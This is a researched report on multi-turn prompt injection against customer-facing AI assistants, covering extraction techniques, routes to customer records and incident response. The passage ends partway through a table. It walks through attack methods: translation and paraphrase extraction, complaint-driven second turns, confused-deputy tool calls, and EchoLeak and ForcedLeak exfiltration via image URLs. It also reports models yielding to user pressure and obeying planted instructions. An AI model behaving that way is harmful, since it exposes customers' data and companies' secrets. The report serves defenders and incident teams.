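# Multi-turn prompt injection against customer-facing AI assistants: detecting it, containing it and notifying the breach

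## How AI assistants work and what a multi-turn attack on one is

Many companies answer their customers through an AI assistant, which is a chat window on a website or in an app that uses a large language model. The model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a small piece of text). A typical assistant can explain the returns policy, and often it can also look up an order, change an address or reset a password. Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works toward a goal over several messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

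An attacker can extract the system prompt or customer records. The system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation to fix the assistant's role, rules and tools. Leaking it mainly harms the company, because the text may be a trade secret or may show an intruder where the defences are. Leaking customer records exposes other people's information and can oblige the company to inform regulators and the customers, often by a deadline.

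### The parts of an assistant

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of text that go into a model's input: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs.

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks where a parcel is. The shop's software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends the text to the model. It may also fetch documents or records, such as the help page on delivery times, and add them to the text, which is called retrieval. The model cannot access the order database directly, but it can produce a tool call, a request to other software, in this case an order lookup with the order number filled in. The shop's software runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which generates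 the reply the customer sees.

The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the software resends the conversation history at every turn. Unless the software trims that history, the input at the twentieth message still contains the attacker's first message. It also contains the assistant's earlier answers, including any small concessions it has already made to the attacker.

The order lookup reaches the database through a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than a person. In the simplest designs, this account can read every customer's orders, since any customer might ask. Because all requests reach the database from the same trusted login, the code around the tool has to check that an order belongs to the person in the chat. Some developers leave that check to a sentence in the system prompt, so customers' orders stay private from one another only if the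 model follows that instruction. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of top risks for language-model applications, warns against this and recommends putting authorisation checks in deterministic, auditable systems outside the model.

Banks use much the same arrangement. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe assistants that sit between the user and transaction records, account details, product documentation and support content, and that may call external tools. (They write for Blue41, a company that sells security for such systems.)

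### What there is to steal

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as the engine that runs it. They tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, and more than 80% leaked their prompts. Every leaked prompt contained the application's task and operating rules, enough to let a competitor rebuild it. About 5% also exposed workflow details such as how the application calls its tools and with which parameters, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as API keys, which programs use like passwords to log in to other programs. The tested applications were not the assistants of retailers or banks. Far more than 5% of assistants that depend on an order database probably describe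 their tools in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues found the developer's personal details, such as names, phone numbers and home addresses, in 2.9% of the leaked prompts. Another 4.7% exposed material from the application's knowledge base, including private documents. A company that has leaked only its system prompt should therefore check the prompt for personal data before concluding that none was exposed.

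MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes system prompts as valuable intellectual property. OWASP advises treating the prompt as neither a secret nor a security control, partly because attackers can work out many of its rules by using the assistant and watching the results. The two positions are compatible, since a company can have a legal claim to its prompt and still be unwise to build anything that depends on keeping it secret.

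It is uncertain whether drawing out a system prompt through a chat window is theft of a trade secret, and two suits by OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for doctors, ended without a decision on the question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. The complaint alleged "dozens" of prompt injection attacks by someone impersonating a medical provider in Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). OpenEvidence counted its system prompt among its "crown jewels", but the suit ended shortly after filing, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide. In June 2025 OpenEvidence brought a similar suit against another competitor, Doximity, which denied the allegations and countersued. 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, reports that OpenEvidence later dropped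 its trade-secret claim and continued on computer-fraud and contract grounds, and that a judge let both sides' claims go forward in January 2026. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported the settlement in October.

Customer records fit the definition in MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, which covers private user data and proprietary information, whether it comes from the model's training data, connected data sources or other users. For a customer-service assistant, the connected sources matter most because they hold orders, addresses and account histories.

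### Why injection is possible

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's rules, the customer's question and a retrieved help page all reach the model as one stream of text.

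Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Developers can similarly prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from text, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

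Model developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the stream in role tags, which identify it as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own words. They also train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the tags work. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. On injected text, the classifiers identified the role whose style the text imitated rather than the role in its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion, as measured by the classifiers, was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

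Training still helps models refuse many attacks of a familiar kind. Ye and colleagues argue that much of this resistance comes from memorizing known patterns, so a new phrasing can get around it. If a company's assistant refused last month's attacks, that is weak evidence that it will refuse next month's.

David C recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into acting for them. This helps estimate the damage from an attack, because the worst an attacker who can steer the model could do is whatever they could do with direct access to its tools. If those tools use a broad service account, that may include reading the whole customer table.

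### Injection, jailbreaking, extraction and disclosure

People use "prompt injection" loosely for everything that goes wrong in a chat window. An incident team needs to keep four events apart.

| Event | What has happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model followed an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's | Whether anything confidential came out |
| Jailbreaking | The attacker got the model past its safety training or its rules about what to refuse | Whether the output was confidential or merely unwelcome |
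| System prompt extraction | The attacker obtained the hidden instructions, word for word or in substance | Whether the attacker went on to reach any records |
| Disclosure of personal data | Someone received data about a person without authorisation | How it happened, and how many other people it affects |

Nayan and colleagues point out that injection or jailbreaking can help an attacker extract a prompt, but that achieving one of these objectives does not prove the attacker achieved another. For example, a log that shows the assistant reciting its instructions is proof only of prompt extraction.

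Published definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) defines prompt injection partly as bypassing safeguards, which many people would call jailbreaking. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly. It defines injection as the entry of hostile instructions into the model's input, and jailbreaking as the escalation that overcomes a refusal. It adds that injection alone may be enough when the instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. In customer service, looking up an order is the assistant's job, so a thief who gets it to look up someone else's order may never trigger a refusal. A team that searches its logs for jailbreaks would then find none. If the lookup tool does not check who owns an order, there may be no injection to find either,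 because the thief can simply ask about another customer's order number.

Injection can also be direct, where the attacker types instructions into the chat, or indirect, where the attacker hides them in a document, email or record that the model later reads. Vissers and Van hamme needed only a €0.02 transfer to a Bunq customer, with instructions in the payment description, to turn the bank's assistant into a channel for phishing. The instructions took effect when the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The multi-turn attacks that matter for customer assistants are mostly direct, because the attacker has to see each answer and adjust the next message.

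### Sessions and campaigns

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and the assistant, logged under one identifier. Nayan and colleagues give a mild example of how an attack can build up within a session. A user asks about the assistant's guidelines, which is reasonable, and later asks for more precise wording, which could pass for a request to clarify. Only the sequence of requests shows that the user is trying to get the exact text of the hidden instructions. The attacker they describe also mixes in ordinary requests and learns from refusals as well as answers.

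A campaign is a set of related attack sessions run by the same people, often over days and through several accounts. Opening a new chat normally clears the history that the model receives, but the attacker remembers what earlier sessions revealed. Ten short sessions under ten names can therefore add up to one long attack, while each looks in the log like a customer who lost interest. Nayan and colleagues' detector works within a single session, and they explicitly exclude attackers who cooperate across accounts. That limit is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves a gap that a patient attacker can use.

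### The stages of an attack and of the response

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, borrowing the idea of a "kill chain" from the study of conventional malware. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents and found many that passed through four or more stages (at least twenty-one by the paper's abstract, at least fifteen by its introduction). Some of their stages, such as spreading from one system to another, matter less for theft through a chat window. Four are enough to follow a typical case:

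1. Probing. The attacker finds out what the assistant can do, which tools it has and what it refuses. MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* includes in this category the search for keywords that reveal available functions, which help an attacker write later messages.
2. Prompt extraction. The attacker obtains some or all of the system prompt. Besides naming tools and rules, the text can serve as a template: according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a model is more likely to comply with input that resembles its own instructions.
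3. Reaching records. The attacker gets the model to issue tool calls or retrievals for data that the attacker has no right to see.
4. Taking the records out. In a direct attack this usually needs no special channel, because the assistant's reply carries the data to the attacker's screen.

Brodt and colleagues caution that attackers may skip stages, combine them or run several at once. An attacker who has guessed the assistant's tools from ordinary use does not need the system prompt, so a suspicious session may still be an attack even if it contains no attempt to extract the prompt. The early stages tend to leave traces, however. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and suggests that failed tool calls could reveal one before it succeeds.

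The response also follows a sequence. The team detects suspicious activity, then confirms that the attack is real and that the text the assistant gave out was genuine, not invented by the model. During containment, the team stops further loss before repairing the cause, for instance by switching off the order lookup. During scoping, it establishes whose data the attacker obtained, which data, and when. It then notifies regulators and customers, and repairs the weakness so that the assistant can return to service.

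General incident frameworks divide the work differently. The Coalition for Secure AI follows the lifecycle of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a single phase, "respond", covers containment, removal of the root cause and disclosure to affected users. When customer records are at stake, separating these tasks helps because each needs different people and the legal deadline for notification can arrive well before the repair is finished. The order of the steps can also change if records seem to be leaking through the chat window, when a team may reasonably turn off the lookup tool before confirming the attack.

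## How the system prompt is extracted

An attacker can often get an assistant's system prompt just by asking for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to attack 41 commercial models, and 33 described their instructions when asked a single question about themselves. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, required a longer conversation. Attackers therefore need multi-turn extraction mainly for models that refuse the first request.

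In the widest test so far, from November 2026, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*) put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of every model in a catalogue of 363, with an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, which a human researcher steered much of the time, tried to extract the code through ordinary chat messages and succeeded with 296 models. Another 17 could not answer (some produce only audio, for example), so the success rate among the rest was about 86%.

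### Types of extraction attempt

Open requests either name the hidden instructions or ask the assistant to describe the guidelines it works under. Searching the logs for a few obvious words will find many but not all of these requests. Zheng and colleagues found that some search assistants refused a direct request and then disclosed much the same content when the agent avoided the usual terms.

Repetition and completion traps exploit the way a model continues text. The attacker supplies the start of a passage that the hidden instructions would naturally continue, or asks the model to keep repeating a passage with a gap where the instructions would go. Nayan and colleagues call such attempts implicit because the message may never openly ask for anything secret.

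In role confusion, the attacker makes a message look as if it comes from someone entitled to see the instructions, or presents the whole conversation as something else. In Serpa and colleagues' test, twenty-one models revealed the code when the agent presented the chat as a document that needed labelling, but only one did when the agent claimed the request was for a compliance audit.

Re-encoding means asking for the instructions in another form, such as a translation, a simpler version or a new layout. In the same test, this type of request extracted the code from the most models, with 116 including it in a French translation of their instructions and another 67 in a plainer English rewrite. These counts don't rank the techniques, because French translation came first and each model left the test once it revealed the code, so later techniques were tried only on models that had resisted the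 earlier ones. The main difficulty for defenders is that a search for the prompt's exact English text will miss a French copy. Tool names and code strings are better search terms because they often stay the same in translation.

In gradual paraphrase, the attacker slowly gets the assistant to agree to small disclosures within a session before asking for the exact wording. Zheng and colleagues' agent needed 11 such turns for GPT-5.2-codex, one of the most resistant models. Extraction usually produces a description of the prompt. Only 2% of the prompts they recovered were verbatim, while 29% were detailed accounts of specific rules and 68% gave little more than the assistant's identity and some generic guidelines.

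In an automated search, an attacking model chooses among all these techniques. Zheng and colleagues gave their agent 14 single-message techniques and 14 multi-turn patterns, and allowed it 20 attempts per target. The agent scored each technique as r + √2 × √(ln N / n), where r is the technique's success rate so far, N is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that technique. The second term is large for techniques the agent has hardly tried, so the agent keeps testing those while favouring techniques that have worked. In a trial against a known prompt, this method took five attempts to reach an accuracy that random choice reached in ten.

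Such an attacker needs little expertise or attention. Serpa and colleagues' agent ran unattended for about five and a half hours and extracted the code from 59 more models. The attack also leaves a lot of evidence, since most attempts fail and many are variations on one request. AdvGuard, a detector by Nayan and colleagues, uses this pattern to recognise attacks.

Serpa and colleagues' agent never got the code from 50 models, including some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researcher then steered about 2,700 further conversations, which produced one more success. Serpa and colleagues rightly warn that this shows only that their attempts failed. Even so, these models differ from older ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which revealed the code when asked for a paraphrase. A company should find out which model its assistant runs on before assuming either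 result applies.

How much of a system prompt an attacker can extract also depends on the assistant's design. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an established attack on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and when the software showed users only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool traces. Customer assistants tend to have both features, so tests on short prompts may overstate their risk. Li and colleagues then built an attack that recovers some of what the first one missed by reconstructing the prompt one section at a time.

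### What a second message can add

*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a follow-up message on ten models in March 2024. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment isolates the effect unusually well. Each model answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine, with 200 questions per domain. Its prompt contained task instructions and two short documents relevant to the question.

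The attack took two turns. In the first, the attacker asked a normal question and also requested the contents of the prompt. In the second, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten to provide them and repeated the request. This exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user who objects. The average success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. For GPT-4 it rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so the model's resistance to the first message did not predict its resistance to the second.

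Repeating the request and adding the complaint both contributed to the attack's success. In a smaller run, a second message that only repeated the request succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% when it also included the complaint. The first-turn figures are probably somewhat too high, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about a third of the first-turn replies that their scoring method had counted as leaks were not leaks.

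After the second message, the seven proprietary models revealed both their instructions and the retrieved documents in 67.9% of cases. Retrieved text is in the same input as the system prompt, so a request for one can also reveal the other. A team that finds a leaked prompt in a log should therefore read the whole reply, in case it also contains a customer's record.

### How often public applications leak

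In the June 2026 study of 1,200 public applications, Yang and colleagues tested prompts that developers had written for real use, whereas laboratory tests use prompts that researchers wrote or planted. They chose 200 applications on each of six platforms, across categories and levels of popularity. They took publicly available attack messages from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times because a model's answers vary.

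Leakage occurred in 1,064 of 1,200 applications (89%), ranging from 81% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least resistant. An earlier survey by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which Serpa and colleagues cite, similarly found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable.

About 52% of the leaking applications, roughly 550, had prompts that included the most common defence, an instruction not to reveal the prompt. This does not show that the instruction is useless, because Yang and colleagues could not read the prompts that stayed hidden and so could not tell how many of them also contained it.

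Experiments with known prompts seem to give conflicting results on how much it helps to tell a model to protect its prompt. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling proprietary models to treat the prompt as sensitive cut the second message's success rate by 50 percentage points, to about 32%, but did not help open-source models. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple "do not reveal" instruction on four newer models and measured how close the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt. Similarity fell by only 6% on average, and it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the known attack techniques reduced similarity by 18%.

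Differences in scoring may explain much of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply reproduced about 90% of the wording of the instructions or documents, whereas Zheng and colleagues gave credit for paraphrase. An instruction to keep the prompt secret may well stop a model from reciting it but not from explaining what it contains.

### Why secrecy instructions fail

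Yang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attention drift. Before a model produces each token, its attention mechanism assigns a weight to every token already in its input, and tokens with more weight influence the next token more. They compared the average weight on the secrecy instruction, A_def, with the average weight on the attacker's message, A_adv. The instruction's share is A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

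They calculated this share for 200,000 combinations of system prompt, secrecy instruction and attack on each of three small open models. It tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. They then followed the calculation through its four stages to see where the attacker's message gains its advantage:

1. The model holds an internal representation of every token in its input. At this stage the secrecy instruction and the attacker's message look about equally strong.
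2. It converts each representation into a "key", a list of numbers used for matching. The attacker's tokens gain a very slight lead.
3. It forms a "query" for the token it is about to write and multiplies it with each key to get a score. The query reflects the reply that the model is preparing, and the reply is about the user's latest message, so tokens from that message tend to match better. This is where a clear gap first appears.
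4. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, in which the weight of token i is exp(score i) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Because the function is exponential, a lead of 1 in score means 2.7 times the weight. Most tokens have negative scores and end up with almost no weight, so the few with positive scores largely decide the result, and more of those belong to the attacker.

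On this account, the model follows the latest message over the secrecy instruction because the instruction has little to do with the answer it is writing. The same preference makes the model useful to ordinary customers, which may be why developers find it hard to remove.

The evidence comes from only three models, which have seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones behind most current assistants. A correlation between attention and leakage also does not prove that one causes the other. Yang and colleagues' defence, AREA, shifts attention back to the instruction and greatly reduces leakage, but it also directly trains the model to refuse, so its success does not prove that the shift in attention caused the reduction.

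### Telling a real leak from invented text

A model asked for its instructions may make some up, so outsiders who cannot see the real prompt have to judge by consistency. Yang and colleagues sent the same message ten times and treated the result as a possible leak if content with the same meaning came back at least seven times. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation instead.

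A real prompt should come out the same each time because the model reads it from its input, while an invented one should change between attempts. Zheng and colleagues made the test stricter by also comparing the results of different techniques. Where they knew the true prompt, consistency had a 0.94 correlation with accuracy. Their extraction of the prompt for Grok, xAI's assistant, scored 0.89 for similarity to the version that xAI publishes.

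Extracted text can be the same on every attempt and still be false. Eleven of the 41 models in Zheng and colleagues' study named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever technique the agent used. The likely cause is training on other models' output. A model could similarly produce the same plausible, generic rules in ten out of ten attempts even if none of them were in its prompt.

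The company that runs the assistant has a better test, because it can compare the logged reply with the system prompt that was live at the time. Nayan and colleagues distinguish verbatim, near-verbatim and semantically equivalent leakage. Detecting the last kind requires a human reader or a comparison of meaning, because scores that count shared words can badly mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt telling an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise the events. A text saying that the agent must refuse to do so scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase in a different format scored 27.

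Specific details, such as an unusual refund threshold or the internal name of a tool, are the best evidence that a reply contains the real prompt, because they are hard to guess. A reply containing only rules about being polite and helpful proves very little, since almost any assistant's prompt includes them. A tool name that matches nothing in the company's systems suggests that the model invented at least part of the text. An attacker can collect a prompt a few lines at a time, so the team should also put together fragments from the whole session. The repeat test remains useful when the company has not kept old versions of its prompt, or when nobody can match a submitted screenshot to a log. It is best run on a test copy with the same model and settings, away from live customer data.

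### Secrecy and the seriousness of a leak

Security specialists and developers disagree about how much a confirmed leak matters. OWASP advises developers never to rely on the system prompt staying secret, because it sees the real risk in what they put into the prompt or rely on it to enforce. Its 2025 entry gives the example of a bank whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit helps an attacker get around it if only the prompt enforces it, but not if the payment system does.

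OWASP published a new edition of its list on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new edition renames the category "hidden context exposure" and widens it to anything in the model's input that users are not supposed to see. That can include tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. SecureFlag, a company that teaches secure programming, summarises the advice to developers as designing as if attackers can discover all of it.

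Many developers still treat the system prompt as intellectual property and expect it to stay private. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers whose applications leaked their prompts, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract them. But xAI chose to publish Grok's prompt, so not all commercial developers think the prompt is worth keeping secret.

The practical dispute is whether a company can rely on keeping its system prompt secret as part of its defences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology cannot keep it secret. That conclusion looks too strong for the newest systems, at least against the attacks tried so far, because some models resisted extraction in tests by Serpa and colleagues. But a company would be taking a large risk if the safety of its customers' records depended on that resistance lasting, and OWASP's rule is easy to follow. The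 prompt's commercial value is a reason to make extraction harder, with tools such as AREA or PromptKeeper, but it does not change what the prompt can safely contain.

How serious a leak is depends on what the prompt contains. Serpa and colleagues give the example of their random code, which is worthless on its own, but leaking it could lead to a data breach if the prompt describes the same string as the key to a customer database. The contents that Yang and colleagues found in leaked prompts call for quite different responses.

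| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Task and operating rules | 100% | Check whether software enforces each rule that protects data or money |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | Review recent tool calls and the permissions behind them |
| Knowledge base content, including private documents | 4.7% | Check for confidential or personal data |
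| Developers' personal details | 2.9% | Treat as a possible personal data breach |
| Credentials, such as API keys | 1.6% | Revoke them at once and look for misuse |
| Defence rules against injection and jailbreaking | 0.8% | Expect attacks that aim at the gaps in them |

Leaked credentials are the most urgent problem because an attacker can use them without going through the assistant again. One popular travel-planning application had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, and the developer cancelled the key after hearing from Yang and colleagues. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu formally rated the leaks, both as medium severity.

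A single severity rating for all prompt leaks is of little use to an incident team. A leaked prompt that only sets the assistant's tone and opening hours may need only a log entry and a review of what else the attacker tried. If the prompt includes an instruction not to discuss other customers' orders, and no code checks who owns an order, the leak is urgent even though the text contains no secret. It shows the attacker that those records are protected only as long as the model follows the instruction.

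## How the attack reaches customer records

To see customer records, an attacker who has the system prompt must still make the software around the model fetch the data and deliver it somewhere the attacker can read it. A leaked prompt speeds this up. If it names an order-lookup tool and its parameters, the attacker knows what to request and in what form. It may also reveal a limit the attacker has to get around, such as three tries at a security code. Akdag's *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* describes an authorised test of a live support chatbot in which someone with only a browser and no login could extract the whole prompt and the internal tool schemas, which define the inputs each tool accepts.

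Attackers can also succeed without the prompt, because an assistant will often describe its own tools. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a 2025 account by a researcher at the security company Zenity, covers customer-service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Researchers got one agent to reveal its knowledge sources and tools, and then the contents of its customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps customer and sales records. The agent emailed the data to a researcher, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*.

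CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* explains that this was a demonstration, for which Zenity built a replica of an agent used by the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce test system. Microsoft paid an $8,000 bounty, and the injection Zenity used no longer works. Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but that count does not show how many could read customer records.

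Attackers reach records by four main routes. In each, a different control fails and the evidence is in a different place.

### Tools that run with the company's rights

If the database checks only the lookup tool's service account, it approves every request, including an attacker's request for a stranger's order. David C warns of this confused deputy problem, in which the system checks what the deputy (here, the lookup tool) may do but not whom it is acting for. The control that fails is authorisation, because no software checks that the record belongs to the person in the chat.

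Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes two assistants used by a company's staff. During a month-long authorised attack, the assistants acted through service accounts with excessive rights and did not apply the permissions of the person asking. SRLabs, a security research firm, found an online AI agent exposing access tokens (strings that work like temporary passwords). The tokens gave access to read every user profile in an organisation with millions of employee accounts. A misconfigured debugging setting had revealed them, so the researchers did not have to manipulate the model.

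Some companies check the customer's identity but then look up a different person's records. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes De Ceukelaire's tests of such agents, which earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In one technique, the mail system verified one sender address, the agent looked up the account of a second address in the same message, and the attacker received the answer. In another, the attacker logged in with their own email address, written in an unusual form that also contained the victim's. The mail system ignored the extra part, while the customer database treated it as the account to look up.

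That second technique exploited a fault in ordinary code, and searching the message for prompt injection would find nothing. A team can detect the attack in the tool-call log, where the verified customer and the owner of the returned record are different people, but only if the log records both. For assistants that answer by email, the team should also compare the recipients of each reply with the address on the account, because some of De Ceukelaire's tests obtained the data just by copying the attacker in.

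### Documents the customer may not see

Retrieval creates a similar problem with documents. Suppose a company lets its assistant search old support tickets to reuse good answers. The tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and if the search's permission filter fails, a search for "damaged sofa" may return a stranger's case. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, argue that when a user lacks clearance, the search should return nothing relevant, so that the model has to answer that it does not know.

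The weaker design retrieves the document anyway and tells the model to keep it confidential. The text is then in the model's input, exposed to all the extraction techniques that work on system prompts. Balashov and colleagues note that even a list of sources can reveal information, because a file name may show what the file is about. They tried giving the model only a description of each document, such as its length and topic. That prevented detailed leaks, but the assistant could no longer answer specific questions.

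The main trace is the retrieval log, which should show every document the search returned, including those that never appeared in a reply. Another sign is a reply that quotes an internal document when the question did not call for it. Neither helps if the company trained the model on customer records, because the model can then repeat memorised text without retrieving anything.

### Memory and storage that users share

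Some assistants keep notes between conversations, or work in an inbox or thread that many people write to. The failed control here is isolation, which should keep one person's stored text out of another person's session. Beede found that threads with several users could confuse the assistants about context.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a two-step version of the attack on an AI agent that reads a support inbox. The attacker sends an email that appears to come from an outside service and tells the agent what to do with that service's next message. The agent remembers the instruction, and when the service later sends a genuine login code, the agent passes it to the attacker. The code in their example opened the company's own social media account, but the same method could leak customers' messages if the inbox also receives them.

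They also describe an attack on support systems that number their cases in sequence and give each case its own email address. An attacker can place the same instruction in every open case within a range by copying one message to a hundred consecutive addresses. The agent then summarises each case and sends the summary out.

This leaves a fairly visible trace, because identical text arrives in many unrelated cases at once. A planted memory is harder to find. The instruction and the theft may be days apart and in different sessions, so a team that reads only the session where data leaked will not see the cause. The team also needs a record of who wrote each stored entry and which later sessions used it.

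### Instructions hidden in records and emails

In indirect injection, the assistant replies to its user rather than the attacker, so the attacker also needs a way to get the data out. The developer Simon Willison lists three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data to the attacker. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of them, and that the means of sending data out is generally the easiest to remove.

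EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of the researchers who found it, at the company Aim Security. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The text addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag it. It repeated them under headings on common office topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email.
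2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents.
3. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual way but missed a less common notation.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from, blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. That service carried the data to the attacker.

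Ravia calls the core fault a "scope violation", because an email from outside the organisation could direct the model to the organisation's internal data. He compares this to a program with few privileges borrowing the powers of a privileged one, which is the confused deputy problem again. The employee saw nothing more alarming than a broken image, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). The email had also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

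The flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce is closer to customer service because the attacker submitted instructions through a public web form. Noma Labs describes it in *ForcedLeak* (2025). The form collected enquiries from potential customers and stored them in the CRM. Most fields accepted no more than 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000, enough for detailed instructions. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, it also followed the attacker's instructions, collecting other people's email addresses and putting them in the URL of an image. Salesforce's policy allowed the image's domain, which the researchers had bought for $5 after its registration expired.

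Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted the addresses to which agents could send output. In August 2025, before the flaw became public, Salesforce had announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would ask for confirmation before actions such as resetting a password or changing contact details. Confirmation helps when a hidden instruction would trigger an action without the customer's knowledge, but it helps less when the attacker is the person in the chat and can confirm the action. The listed actions also did not include reading records.

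The assistant in Superhuman, an email application, failed in much the same way as Copilot. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a malicious email took effect when the user asked for a summary of recent mail, without the user having to open it. The assistant put the contents of other emails into an image address that submitted them to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed the form's domain because it also hosts Google Docs. *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that PromptArmor later got data out of OpenAI's Codex through a Google Form too. OpenAI fixed the flaw after learning of it in April 2026. A list of trusted domains is weak protection if any of them accepts and stores data from strangers.

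In Superhuman's case, the user's network log showed the stolen text inside the image request, so teams should look for long web addresses that carry data, even when they lead to trusted domains. They may still find nothing on their own equipment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that in ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, the provider's servers sent the request, so it could be missing from the user's browser and the company's device logs.

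An email can contain a formatted version for people and a plain-text version for software, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that the two can have entirely different content. An investigator who opens a malicious email of this kind in the usual way sees a harmless request, so the team should examine the raw message.

### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

Researchers found all these flaws and reported them to the companies concerned. The public evidence that anyone used them against real customers is thin.

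| Case | Dates | What the researchers showed | Evidence about real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Found January 2025, fixed May, public June 11 | One email could extract anything in Copilot's input | Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected |
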